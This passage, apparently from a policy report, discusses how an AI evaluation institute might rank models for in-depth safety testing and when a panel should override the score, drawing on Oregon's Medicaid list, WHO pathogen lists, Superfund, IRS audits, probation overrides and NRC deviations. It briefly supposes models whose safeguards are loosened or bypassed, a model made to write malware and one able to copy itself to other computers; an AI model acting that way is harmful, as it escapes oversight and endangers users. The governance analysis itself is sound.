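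By late 2025 Oregon was moving away from its prioritized list. *Work Group Mounts Effort to Save Oregon's Prioritized List* (COHO, 2025) quotes one supporter who fears that politicians will end up making the decisions instead of health professionals. COHO is a coalition of health plans with a stake in the outcome.

The lesson from Oregon for AI evaluators is that when a panel changes most of a ranking, it is using criteria that aren't in the score and should try to write them down. Oregon is a worse guide to how precise a score needs to be, because it funded roughly three-quarters of its list, so mistakes in the order near the top didn't affect what was funded. An institute that can evaluate only three of a hundred candidates has its cutoff near the top, where such mistakes can change which ones it evaluates.

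Oregon also applied its list only to treatment. Medicaid always paid for the tests needed to diagnose a patient, however expensive, and diagnosis is the service that most resembles an AI evaluation. An AI institute can likewise run cheap automated tests on every model before it ranks any for deep review, but it still has to ration the deep review itself.

### The WHO's lists of pathogens

The WHO makes lists of pathogens (disease-causing microbes) for different purposes. One names the antibiotic-resistant bacteria for which the world most needs new drugs and other measures. For the 2024 edition, it scored bacteria on eight criteria: deaths, non-fatal illness, number of cases, trends in resistance, ease of spread, how well people can prevent the infection, how well doctors can treat it, and whether new drugs are in development.

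The last criterion makes this a list of research priorities, not just dangers. Two bacteria may do equal harm, but if several promising drugs are already in development against one, another research grant will probably achieve more against the other. An AI institute could likewise give a model fewer points if a competent evaluator is already testing it.

To set the weights, the WHO asked specialists to choose between pairs of imaginary bacteria. One might cause more deaths while the other was harder to treat, with everything else equal. A specialist who picks the first shows that the difference in deaths matters more to them than the difference in treatability, and software can calculate weights from many such choices. This method should also keep specialists from ignoring how much the candidates differ, which is the usual problem with rating the importance of criteria directly. An expert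 group then reviewed the results, and the WHO sorted the bacteria into critical, high and medium priority.

In 2017 the WHO left tuberculosis out of the ranking because it was already an established global priority. Anyone who read only the list could have concluded that it wasn't a priority. In 2024 the WHO used a separate analysis with adapted criteria to assess tuberculosis that resists rifampicin, one of the main drugs against the disease, and placed it in the critical group.

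An AI institute may have similar cases, such as a risk that already has its own permanent testing team. It makes sense to leave that risk out of the ranking, but the published list should still include it and explain why it has no rank. Otherwise a developer might think the institute isn't worried about it.

The WHO also keeps a list of diseases that could cause major epidemics and need urgent research. In 2018 it added "Disease X", which stands for a serious epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to make people ill. The WHO could not have chosen Disease X by formula, because nobody can score the death rate or spread of an unknown disease. It added Disease X so that researchers would also work on tools that could help against many diseases, such as vaccine methods that can be adapted quickly.

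In 2024 the WHO shifted its approach to epidemic research towards whole families of pathogens. Scientists study one or more representative members of a family, hoping that what they learn will help if another member starts an epidemic. This makes preparation for Disease X more specific, since researchers can work on the families most likely to produce it.

An institute can't build a test for a risk that nobody has thought of, but it can reserve some specialist time for open-ended testing, in which experts explore a model without looking for a particular danger. It can also group models that share an underlying system or the same safeguards, and examine one from each group in depth. Related models may be less alike than related viruses, however, because a developer can remove a model's safeguards or add a skill with a little more training. Evaluators should therefore run quick tests on the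 other models in a group before assuming that a finding applies to them.

### The score for polluted sites

The EPA's Superfund programme deals with the worst polluted sites in the US. Sites on its National Priorities List can get federal money for long-term cleanup, and the main way onto the list is through a score called the Hazard Ranking System. Assessors score each site from 0 to 100 on four pathways by which pollution can reach people or the environment: groundwater, surface water, soil and air. Since 2017 the soil pathway has also covered pollution that seeps into buildings from below. The EPA combines the four scores with a root-mean-square:

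site score = √[(groundwater² + surface water² + soil² + air²) ÷ 4]

A site qualifies if it scores at least 28.5. The formula squares each pathway's score before averaging, so one high score counts for more than several moderate ones, as these invented sites illustrate.

| Pathway scores | Ordinary average | Site score | Qualifies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57, 0, 0, 0 | 14.25 | 28.5 | Yes, just |
| 40, 40, 0, 0 | 20 | 28.3 | No |
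| 30, 30, 25, 25 | 27.5 | 27.6 | No |

The first site is the only one to qualify, although it has the lowest average. That is reasonable if badly contaminated drinking water alone justifies a cleanup. The formula is a compromise between adding the scores and using only the highest.

Among the six invented AI models, E has an equally weighted average of 5.7, a full point behind C and D, because its 10 for doubt about safeguards can't make up for its 2 for reach. The compromise, a root-mean-square of the same three scores, gives A 7.3, B 7.2, C 6.8, D 6.7 and E 6.6. E still misses the top three, but is close enough that a panel would probably discuss it. An institute that worries about models with one extreme feature could use this formula instead of a trigger, and avoid a trigger's sudden jump between a 9 and a 10.

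The EPA chose the cut-off of 28.5 to produce a list of about 400 sites, the minimum Congress required when it set up the programme in 1980. The agency kept the number when it revised the scoring system in 1990. This was a sensible way to start a programme, but the cut-off doesn't mark the point where a site becomes dangerous, and a score of 28.3 doesn't mean a site is safe. The cut-off would probably have been different if Congress had asked for 200 sites or 800.

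An AI institute will also choose its cut-off largely by how many reviews it can carry out. It should say so, or developers will advertise scores below the cut-off as evidence that their models are safe. It should recalculate the cut-off when its staff grows or shrinks.

A site can get onto the Superfund list without a score of 28.5 in two ways. Each state may once name a site as its top priority, whatever the site's score. A site can also qualify if the federal agency for toxic substances issues a health advisory recommending that people move away from it. The EPA must then also find that the site is a significant threat to public health, and expect long-term cleanup to be more cost-effective than an emergency removal of the waste.

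The states' route resembles a golden ticket, except that each state can use it only once. A state therefore can't fill the list with political favourites, and it has good reason to save its nomination for a site that the score badly underrates. If several governments shared an AI evaluation institute, each could have one nomination a year on the same principle. The health advisory is closer to a trigger, but it depends on experts' findings about one site rather than on a single number, so it is slower and less likely to be set off by mistake.

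Superfund's procedure takes time that AI evaluators may not have. Assessors inspect a site and often take samples before they score it, and the EPA then publishes a proposal and invites comments before it lists the site. The polluted ground stays in place during this process. An institute that has a model for three weeks before release has much less evidence when it chooses what to evaluate in depth, and it can't hold a public consultation. It could still publish its criteria for comment in advance and explain individual choices afterwards.

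### Choosing which tax returns to audit

The IRS can audit only a small share of tax returns. Since the late 1960s it has used a computer formula, the Discriminant Function, to help choose among individual returns. The formula compares the entries on a return with patterns from past audits and gives high scores to returns where an audit is likely to change the tax owed. Experienced examiners called classifiers then review high-scoring returns. They reject those with an innocent explanation, such as large but well-documented medical costs, and identify the items to question on the rest.

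This method, shortlisting by score, suits the work because a computer can compare millions of returns and a human classifier can read an attached note that the formula leaves out. An AI institute could divide the work in the same way, using automated test results to produce a shortlist and having specialists read the developer's documents before choosing from it. The specialists could also decide which part of a model to examine, since a high total score doesn't show evaluators where to start.

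Besides using the score, the IRS selects returns for audit based on conditions that work like triggers. For instance, a return may not match what employers and banks reported, or it may involve a business partner whose return is already under audit.

The IRS also audits a random sample of taxpayers, including people whose returns look ordinary. Statisticians use the results to estimate how much tax people fail to pay and to update the formula. If the IRS learned only from returns that the formula had selected, it would never discover a new kind of cheating that earned a low score. Auditors would keep looking for the old kinds, and their findings would seem to confirm that the formula worked.

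Random audits are unpopular because they burden many people who have done nothing wrong. The IRS last ran its original programme on returns for 1988, and cancelled a planned successor in the 1990s after objections in Congress. It kept choosing audits with a formula based on increasingly old evidence until it began a new programme, the National Research Program, with returns for 2001. It designed this programme to be less intrusive, partly by checking items against records it already held before asking the taxpayer for proof.

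An AI institute could likewise lighten its random checks by starting with a developer's existing test results and testing further only where those leave a gap. It would still learn much more slowly than the IRS, which can audit thousands of returns at random. Each audit also gives the IRS a clear result in dollars of extra tax. An evaluation that finds nothing is harder to interpret, so evaluators should record how thoroughly they tested as well as what they found.

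The IRS keeps the details of its formula secret because people who knew them could adjust their returns to score just below the level that prompts a review. Developers could do the same with a published score for AI models, for example by splitting one large release into several that each fall below the cut-off. But developers can only challenge a score if they know how it is calculated. An institute can meet both needs fairly well by publishing its criteria and weights, keeping the exact cut-off secret, and choosing some models at random so that no score guarantees that a developer will avoid in-depth evaluation.

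## Whether overrides improve on the score

Most of the designs above let people change the score's selections, because people notice things that a formula leaves out. They may also see things that aren't there, or count the same thing twice. Researchers have measured the results of overrides in sales forecasting, probation, child protection and the courts, and most of their findings are unfavourable.

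### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of turning information about a person into a prediction. In the clinical method, someone thinks the case over, perhaps with colleagues. In the mechanical method, an equation or table gives the prediction. Meehl had only about 20 comparisons. By 1996 there were 136, and Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* reported that the mechanical method was almost always at least as accurate.

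Its advantage was modest, however. In a meta-analysis of the 136 studies, Grove and colleagues (2000) found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas clearly won in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%, depending on how the analysis was done. In the rest, neither had a clear lead. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a later preface to Meehl's book, in which Meehl put the experts' share of wins at no more than 5%.

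These results are a good reason not to replace a score with a discussion. They are less informative about overrides, because most of these studies compared experts' own judgements with the formula's. A panel that starts from a ranking can accept most of the order and change one or two places. In principle, it could keep nearly all of the formula's accuracy and add what only its members know.

### Broken legs

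Meehl described when overriding a formula should work. Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the equation. A *broken leg* now means a rare fact that the formula doesn't include and that settles the case almost on its own.

Broken legs, the decisive facts that make a formula wrong, do exist, but people see too many of them, and it takes few mistakes to cancel the benefit. In an invented set of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, 50 contain such a fact. Experts spot 40 of these and correct them. But they also think they see a decisive fact in 10% of the 950 ordinary cases, and reverse the formula in those 95 too. If the formula is right in 70% of ordinary cases, these reversals change about 66 right answers to wrong ones and fix about 28 wrong ones. The net loss of 38 almost cancels the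 gain of 40.

The table shows the overall change in the number of right answers for other false-alarm rates and for better and worse formulas. It assumes that experts are no more likely to see an imaginary broken leg where the formula is wrong than where it is right.

| Share of ordinary cases where experts wrongly see an exception | Formula right in 55% of ordinary cases | Right in 70% | Right in 90% |
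|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +35 | +21 | +2 |
| 10% | +31 | +2 | −36 |
| 20% | +21 | −36 | −112 |

The experts are equally perceptive in every column. Whether they should be allowed to intervene depends heavily on how good the formula is, because a false alarm does little harm when the formula was barely better than chance. For similar reasons, a panel can intervene more safely between models with close scores. Among the six invented models, C led D by only 0.2 points, so swapping them for a bad reason would probably do little damage, while replacing A with F for a bad reason would do a lot.

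People see too many exceptions partly because they can explain almost anything. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, retell a story about the day in 2003 when news broke of Saddam Hussein's capture. US Treasury bond prices rose, and Bloomberg News attributed the rise to the capture. Half an hour later prices fell, and Bloomberg gave the same explanation. A panellist who wants to move a model up the list can likewise nearly always find a reason.

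### Planners who adjust sales forecasts

Companies use software to forecast demand for their products, and their planners then adjust the forecasts by hand. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies, along with actual sales. This is one of the fairest tests of overrides, because both the original and the adjusted forecast can be compared with the outcome in each case.

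In three of the companies, the adjustments made forecasts more accurate on average. Fildes and Goodwin, who reported on the same companies, say the adjustments cut the average error by 3.6 percentage points. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones made little difference and sometimes did harm. Fildes and Goodwin think planners make a large change only when they have solid information, because they will have to answer for it if it goes wrong. Many of the small changes looked like tinkering. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts that come up early, then approve the later ones unchanged once they feel they have justified the meeting.

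The direction of an adjustment mattered even more. Planners were usually right to lower a forecast, but after more than a third of the increases, sales turned out below even the software's original figure. If the three companies had banned increases and kept the reductions, the planners would have cut the average error by more than 20 points instead of 3.6. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encourage.

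Planners at the fourth company, a large retailer, wanted a figure that sales would rarely exceed, so that the shops wouldn't run out of stock. They called this a forecast, although it wasn't their estimate of the most likely sales. When they raised a forecast, the average error went from 32% to 65%, but the researchers had measured that error against the wrong target. Fildes and Goodwin still criticise the planners for never defining what they were estimating or working out how much spare stock was worth paying for.

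The same confusion could easily arise over AI evaluations, since the most dangerous model isn't always the one most worth testing. If a panel overrides the score to choose the most informative tests, a critic who counts how many dangerous models those overrides uncover could rate the panel poorly for missing a goal it didn't have.

One likely reason planners helped, when experts in Meehl's comparisons seldom beat the formula, is that their software was weak. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) explains that the software commonly extrapolated from a product's past sales alone. It could not allow for next month's half-price promotion, which the planner knew about. Broken-leg cases like this are common in demand forecasting.

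That explanation is now less secure. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. They found little evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked. Planners seemed to respond instead to irrelevant or not very informative cues. Similarly, a panel may not benefit from knowing more than the score's designers did.

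It may be better to put people's knowledge into the formula than to let them adjust its result. Van Hove (2024), in *A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting*, reports that Brau and colleagues found this worked better than manual adjustment in the laboratory and in most of their field tests. A panel that has heard about the hospital would therefore raise model E's score for reach and recalculate before anyone asks for an override.

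### Officers who adjust risk levels

US probation officers score the people they supervise on 15 predictors of reoffending, such as criminal history and drug use. The total, from 0 to 18, puts each person in one of four risk levels, and people at higher levels get closer supervision. An officer who thinks the level is wrong may change it with a supervisor's approval. Court policy permits this for certain groups, mainly people convicted of sex offences. For anyone else, the officer has to justify the change in writing.

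Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, followed 259,571 people for two years after their first assessment. Officers had changed the risk level of 27,480 of them (10.6%), and about 99% of the changes were upward. The overrides moved 17,001 people into the top level, which grew from about 22,000 to about 39,000.

Police rearrested 16.9% of those 17,001 people within two years, compared with 18.9% of everyone in the study, so officers had filled the most closely supervised group with people of slightly below-average risk. The researchers also matched people with overrides to similar people without them. Their regression implies that people in the top level without overrides had roughly a 39% chance of rearrest.

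Officers did somewhat better when they used their own discretion instead of following the policy on groups. Of the people they moved to the top level this way, 21.7% were rearrested. That is still lower than the 29.3% rearrested among people with discretionary overrides whom the score had put in the second-highest level.

Cohen and colleagues' main measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who was later rearrested had a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person who wasn't, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would give 0.5. Among people with overrides, the AUC fell from 0.67 under the original levels to 0.56 under the new ones. For discretionary overrides alone, it fell from 0.67 to 0.63.

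The larger fall is partly an artefact, because officers moved 93% of the people with sex-offence overrides to the top level. When nearly everyone in a group has the same level, the group's AUC must be close to 0.5, regardless of who is rearrested. The rearrest rates are better evidence, since they show that the people officers moved up didn't belong at the same level as the people already there.

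Closer supervision might have stopped these people from reoffending, in which case the officers were right about the danger and then averted it. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall rearrest rate was 15.0% under both the original and the adjusted levels. But both rates cover the same 27,480 people, sorted differently, so they would have matched however well supervision worked.

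A better check is to compare people whom the score originally put at the same level. Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten did this in 2016 with 58,524 earlier assessments, in *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*. People with overrides reoffended at about the same rate as others at the same original level. Either the officers had no useful extra information, or supervision happened to cancel the extra risk almost exactly. The first explanation is simpler, though these data can't exclude the second.

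The officers' written reasons also suggest that they often had nothing new to add. In the larger study, the most common reason for a discretionary override was drug or alcohol abuse, which officers cited in 25% of cases. They cited criminal history in about 10%. The score already includes both, so an officer who raises someone's level because of drug use counts it twice. In the 2016 study, other officers mentioned electronic monitoring or unpaid financial penalties, which add work to a case but don't obviously make the person more dangerous.

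Two Canadian studies that Cohen and colleagues summarise count against a defence officers might offer, which is that they weren't trying to predict just any arrest. Like the retailer, they could argue that some errors matter more than others. A sexual assault does far more harm than a shoplifting offence, so it could make sense to watch someone closely even if rearrest is unlikely. But Schmidt and colleagues (2016) measured sexual, violent and non-violent reoffending separately among 388 young offenders, and found that overrides made all three predictions worse. Officers had raised the risk level of 74% of those with sex offences. Wormith and colleagues (2012) also found that overrides worsened predictions on every measure of reoffending, in a sample of about 26,000 adults.

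Overrides can make prediction worse even when most of them lower the risk level, so officers' caution is not the only problem. In *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk* (2018), Guay and Parent studied 3,646 people in Canada. Staff changed the risk level for only 237 of them and lowered it for 144, but prediction for those 237 people got worse. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* reports that 94% of overrides on an Ontario scale raised the risk level, and that the adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well. McCafferty (2015) studied 11,008 young people in Ohio and found a decline in predictive accuracy that was not statistically significant. None of these studies found that overrides improved prediction.

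### When the score itself is wrong

Many child protection agencies in the US use Structured Decision Making, which assigns each family a risk level based on a caseworker's answers to set questions. It has two kinds of override. A policy override, which is a trigger in this report's terms, moves a family to the top level if certain facts are present, such as a deliberate injury to a very young child. A discretionary override lets the caseworker raise the level by one step, with a supervisor's approval.

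The one-step limit looks sensible given the probation figures. Federal officers had no such limit, and 13.5% of their discretionary overrides for people at the lowest level moved the person straight to the highest. A panel could similarly allow itself to promote models just below the cut-off but require more evidence to promote one near the bottom. That would have made E harder to select, however, so the limit protects against bad overrides but also prevents some good ones.

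The best evidence in favour of human discretion also comes from child protection. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible abuse decide which reports to investigate, using a computer system that gives each report a risk score. A technical fault made some of these scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores staff saw with the correct ones. Staff were less likely to follow the system's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

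This is encouraging, because the staff didn't know about the fault. They evidently noticed from other information about the families that something was off. It shows that people can catch a faulty score, but that is easier than improving on a sound one. An institute would want the same protection, since NVIDIA's only published example of a hazard score was one that its own formula couldn't produce. When a panel finds such an error, the remedy is to correct the score for everyone and then check whether there is still a reason for an override.

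### People working with algorithms

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled the results of 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. On average, the two together did worse than the better of them alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision rather than creating something, such as a piece of writing.

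The effect of combining people with an AI system depended on which did better alone, and this matters more for a panel than the average does. When people did better, the combination outperformed both, but when the system did better, adding people made the results worse than the system's own. People who know a subject well also seem able to tell when to trust the system. So a panel that would choose better than the score without help is likely to improve further by using it, but a panel that would choose worse is likely to do worse than the score alone.

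People with the same job can also differ greatly in how well they override a score. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American judges who can override an algorithm's recommendation when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. A ban on overrides would have lost the better decisions of that 10%, but the researchers needed many cases to identify those judges. An institute with one panel and a dozen decisions a year has too few cases to tell which group its panel belongs to, and it can't rely on the panel's own confidence to find out.

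### The outcomes nobody sees

Some of these studies are more trustworthy than others because the outcome is known whatever people decided. A company learns how much it sold whatever its planners forecast, although not how many sales it lost by running out of stock. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) opens with Pennsylvania's parole board, which can see whether the prisoners it releases reoffend on parole but not what those it refuses would have done.

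Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*. The people making the decision also determine which outcomes are available to judge it by, and the missing outcomes aren't a random sample. A parole board may keep the most dangerous people in prison because of something it learned in an interview, such as a threat against a former partner. A formula without access to the interview would then look safe when tested on people who were released, because the people it would have misjudged aren't in the data. This makes the board's judgement look less useful than it is, but the data also leave out the people it was wrong to refuse, which hides those mistakes.

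An institute can't tell from its records whether overrides improve on the score if nobody examines the models that the panel removed. Suppose that the panel makes 40 swaps over several years, and in-depth evaluation finds a serious problem in 12 of the 40 models the panel added. If 6 of the 40 removed models also had serious problems, the overrides led to 6 more findings than following the score would have, but if 20 did, they led to 8 fewer.

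Incidents after release would expose some of the misses, but a miss is more likely to be discovered in a widely used chatbot than in a model that a company runs only for its own staff. A panel that keeps passing over in-house models would therefore look better than it is.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, partly solved the problem for bail decisions. Some judges are more lenient than others, and the courts in their study assigned cases so that different judges had similar defendants. The researchers started with people released by lenient judges, whose outcomes were known. They had an algorithm pick the riskiest of these to jail until the share in jail matched that of a stricter judge, then compared crime among the people the algorithm and the stricter judge left free. They estimated that the algorithm could cut crime by up to about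 25% without jailing more people. The method can't show what would happen if an algorithm released people whom even the lenient judges had jailed.

An institute could borrow this idea by occasionally running a larger round. If it usually evaluates three models, it might set aside enough staff time to evaluate eight once every two years. Before the evaluations begin, the panel would name the three models it would have chosen from the eight, and the institute would record the three with the highest scores. The institute would then see the results for both selections. Random choice, as in the tax audits described earlier, also reaches models outside both selections, but it uses more staff time on models that turn out to be uninteresting.

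### What carries over to AI evaluation

Nobody appears to have published a study of overrides in choosing AI evaluations, so any conclusion has to come from these other fields. They differ from AI evaluation in several ways, some of which strengthen the case for overrides while others weaken it.

An AI evaluation score will be weaker than a probation score. Statisticians built the probation score from the records of many people whose later arrests they could count, while an institute's staff have to choose weights by judgement and may never learn whether they were right. A weaker formula makes overrides more worthwhile, as the broken-leg table shows. In this respect the institute is more like a company whose software uses only past sales. The institute's criteria also go out of date quickly. A list written for chatbots may not cover a model that can copy itself to other computers, so real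 broken-leg cases should be more common among models than among probationers, whose circumstances change slowly as a group.

But the lack of outcome data hurts the panel as well. Probation officers' overrides were poor even though they handle many similar cases and often hear when someone they supervised has been arrested. Specialists who choose AI models for review hear much less about how their choices turned out. New kinds of model also make both the specialists' experience and the criteria less useful. The score's weakness therefore doesn't show that the panel is strong.

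A fixed number of places should help, because a panel with three places can't play safe by adding every model that worries it. An officer, by contrast, can raise one person's level without lowering anyone else's, and is more likely to be blamed for a crime by someone at a low level than for some wasted visits. The panel may still be biased in other ways. Planners erred towards high sales because their colleagues were hoping for them, and an AI panel may favour risks that are in the news or models from developers its members distrust. If most of its swaps favour the same kind of candidate, that is a reason to suspect bias, even if each swap came with a plausible argument.

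The panel also has more time. The retailer's four planners had over 26,000 forecasts to handle each week, and a probation officer usually makes an override alone before a supervisor approves it. A panel that meets every few months can spend an hour on each close call, with several specialists rating the candidates privately and then questioning each other's reasons. The probation studies did not test overrides made this carefully. The modest gains from structured discussion on the Great Barrier Reef questions suggest that this process would improve overrides, but the size of the improvement is unknown.

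An institute would find it very hard to settle the question from its own experience, because it makes so few swaps. Suppose it does an in-depth evaluation of both models in every swap, the one the panel added and the one it removed. A swap is informative only if exactly one of the two has a serious problem. If the panel chose correctly in three-quarters of the informative swaps, the institute would need about 30 of them for an 80% chance of showing, at the usual level of statistical significance, that the panel did better than a coin toss. With one swap every three months, and half of them informative, that would take 15 years, and the models and the panel would be different by then.

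The institute can find out much sooner whether the facts behind an override were true. If the panel chose E because a hospital was about to install it, the institute can call the hospital six months later and ask whether it did. If the panel dropped B as a minor update, quick automated tests can show whether B performs much like its predecessor. An override based on true facts can still be a bad one, but a panel whose facts keep turning out to be false is overriding the score for exceptions that don't exist.

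## What justifies an override

A fact can be true without being a good reason for an override. Even if a government minister does want model E tested, or a hospital is about to install it, the panel still has to decide whether that justifies giving model E another model's place.

### Six kinds of reason

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes its reasons when it departs from a fixed rule, so its records provide real examples. NRC grades the problems at each nuclear power plant green, white, yellow or red, in rising order of safety significance. It then uses a table called the Action Matrix to assign the plant to one of five columns, which determines how closely NRC inspects it. NRC calls a departure from the table a *deviation*. NRC's *ROP Action Matrix Deviations* lists 23 deviations between 2002 and 2015 and explains all but one, although two entries seem to describe the same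 deviation.

The table below sorts the reasons that a panel might give for overriding a ranking of AI models.

| Reason | Can it justify an override? | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong input data | No, staff should correct the score | The document or measurement that gives the right figure |
| A relevant fact that no criterion covers | Yes | Proof of the fact, and a decision that the test could change |
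| Interaction between candidates | Yes | Grounds for thinking that testing one model reveals something about another |
| A value that the weights misstate | Very rarely | New weights, and the selection they would give |
| Duplicated work elsewhere | Yes, to remove a model | Written details of the other evaluator's tests |
| Outside pressure | No, though it may bring a fact that can | The fact, checked independently |

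At the Waterford nuclear plant, the measures were misleading. In 2006 two indicators of how often the plant's safety systems were unavailable would have put it in column 4, which brings a large inspection. NRC judged that the real risk was only at the green level and approved a deviation that treated the plant as if it were in column 1. An institute should correct a misleading measure for every model, as it would a wrong score.

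The most straightforward ground for an override is a fact that no criterion covers. At the Seabrook plant, a chemical reaction was degrading concrete in structures that matter for safety, and in 2012 NRC approved more inspection and analysis than the plant's column called for. A signed contract would prove that the hospital plans to install E, and a written promise to wait for the results would show that somebody will act on them.

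Interactions are harder to prove. Suppose E's developer licenses its safeguards from C's developer but has loosened them so that doctors can ask about dangerous doses. If expert testers can't get past the loose version, they probably couldn't get past C's strict one either, so testing E would reveal something about C. Testing C would reveal little about E. The panel needs an engineer to confirm that the two safeguard systems are the same apart from their settings.

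Complaints about the weights are weak grounds for an override because they apply to every model. Suppose the panel wants A, B and E, and argues that the weights undervalue doubt about safeguards. For E to beat C on its original scores, doubt must have more weight than capability jump and reach combined. With weights of 0.2 for capability jump, 0.2 for reach and 0.6 for doubt, E leads with 7.4, but C and D come next with 6.8, and A and B fall out of the top three with 5.8 and 6.2. No set of weights would put A, B and E in the top three, because any that ranks E above C also ranks C above A. The panel must therefore have some other reason for wanting E. If it does think the weights are wrong, it should change them for every model before the next round.

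Another evaluator's work can justify removing a model if the panel knows which version the evaluator is testing, how thoroughly, and when the institute will see the results. A vague plan isn't enough, since two institutes could each drop a model believing that the other will test it.

Pressure from a minister, a journalist or a developer does not justify an override, but it may come with a reason that does. In 2010, the NRC began watching the San Onofre plant more closely, partly because allegations had risen sharply. A panel should likewise look into a complaint, whatever the rank of the person who made it. It can check whether rank is influencing it by asking if it would do the same had an unknown researcher sent in the same facts.

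One of NRC's deviations fits none of these kinds. In 2010 the three Browns Ferry reactors stayed in their existing column for longer, partly because the inspectors were too busy when the operator was ready for them. Similarly, an institute has good reason to postpone a test if its only virologist is away, but the panel shouldn't record the delay as a judgement that the model matters less.

### The "put it in the criteria" objection

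Someone who distrusts overrides could argue against all of them as follows:

1. If a fact is a good reason to promote one model, it is an equally good reason to promote any other model in the same position.
2. A reason that applies to every model in the same position belongs in the criteria.
3. So an override is either unjustified or a sign that the score needs revising.

Premise 1 is hard to reject. If the hospital's plans justify promoting E, they would justify promoting any model with equally untested safeguards that a hospital was about to install. Appealing to a specialist's hunch about E doesn't help, because it counts for no more than an equally strong hunch from the same specialist about D.

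Premise 2 is more doubtful. Some reasons are too rare to deserve a criterion. If staff need fifteen minutes to find out whether a hospital is about to install a model, checking 100 models takes 25 hours, and the answer might matter once in three years. Other reasons are too urgent to wait for a new criterion, which requires rescoring every model and resetting the weights. Rushing that work could change some models' rankings unintentionally. There are also reasons that nobody has thought of yet. The current manual for the Action Matrix, NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), allows for these. Its example of grounds for a deviation is a type of finding that the grading system didn't anticipate.

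However, urgency and surprise excuse leaving a reason out of the score only until the round ends. After that, staff have time to change the score, and the reason is no longer unforeseen. Rarity is the only one of the three that remains an excuse. Interactions are a different kind of exception because they involve pairs of models, but an institute could still write them into its rule, for instance by giving only one place to models that share the same safeguards.

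The best reply to the objection is to accept most of it and treat each override as a provisional amendment to the rule. The panel acts on its reason now and commits to treating similar models the same way. Staff decide later whether to make the amendment permanent. Aristotle defended exceptions to laws in a similar way, arguing that a judge should fill a gap as the lawmaker would have if he had known of the case.

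NRC has sometimes changed its rules in response to deviations. In 2003 and 2004 it approved deviations to give extra oversight to Indian Point 2 and Cooper, two plants that were recovering from long-standing problems. It then revised the manual so that its regional offices could watch such plants more closely for a year without a deviation. A 2005 deviation for Davis-Besse led NRC to extend this to plants restarting after a long shutdown for safety problems. Those plants can now get extra oversight for up to two years, with a limit of 200 hours of direct inspection unless headquarters agrees to more. But NRC considered a 2005 deviation at Point Beach unique and planned no change to the rules.

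The reply fails if nobody makes the later decision. In October 2005 NRC approved a deviation for Indian Point 2, partly because of radioactive contamination on the site. Its staff called the plant's problems unique and expected no change to the assessment rules, though they noted that the contamination might be a wider concern. NRC renewed the deviation three times, and in 2010 approved another for contaminated groundwater at Vermont Yankee. An institute could avoid this by requiring staff to propose a change to the rule the second time a panel gives the same reason for an override. Staff should test the change on past rounds before adopting it, because a criterion designed around one memorable model might have promoted several others that nobody wanted to evaluate in depth.

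The change can be an exception rather than a new criterion. NRC's rules make one for old design flaws that a plant's owner discovers through a voluntary search. NRC inspects such a flaw separately and doesn't count it towards the plant's column if the owner fixes it promptly, routine checks would probably have missed it, and it doesn't reflect how the owner runs the plant now. This gives owners less reason to avoid looking for flaws. An AI institute could similarly promise not to move a developer up the ranking merely for reporting a weakness in its own safeguards.

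### Reasons that count twice, come late or stay secret

A reason can be true and relevant but already counted in the score, as when probation officers raised people's risk levels because of drug use. NRC has a rule against this double counting. When one equipment failure at a plant both worsens a performance indicator and leads to an inspection finding, NRC recalculates the indicator without the failure. If the indicator is still bad enough to matter, both the indicator and the finding count. Otherwise, NRC counts the failure only once.

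A panel can do something similar by crossing out any reason the score already includes. Once staff have raised E's reach from 2 to 4 because of the hospital, the panel can't cite the number of patients again, but it can still cite the hospital's deadline, which no criterion measures.

Panellists may also choose a model first and find a reason afterwards. They may believe that reason, so asking them to be honest won't solve the problem. Before the discussion starts, each panellist should write down the change they want, their reason for it, and a fact that would change their mind. The chair can then ask whether they would still promote E if the hospital cancelled. If they would, the hospital isn't their reason. People can misjudge what they would do, so staff should also look for similar models in earlier rounds. If the panel passed over another hospital's model last year, it has to explain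 what is different now.

Some reasons would be dangerous to publish. Suppose an intelligence agency warns the institute that criminals have found a way to make D write malicious software. Publishing that reason would advertise the method, but a panel that can say "security" without explaining further can use the word to hide any reason. The institute can publish that it overrode the ranking, and in which direction, and withhold the rest. NRC does this with its security inspections, publishing the cover letters but not the details of the findings. It also withheld the memorandum for a 2002 deviation at Oconee on privacy grounds, but its list still gives the date, the plant and the type of inspection it substituted.

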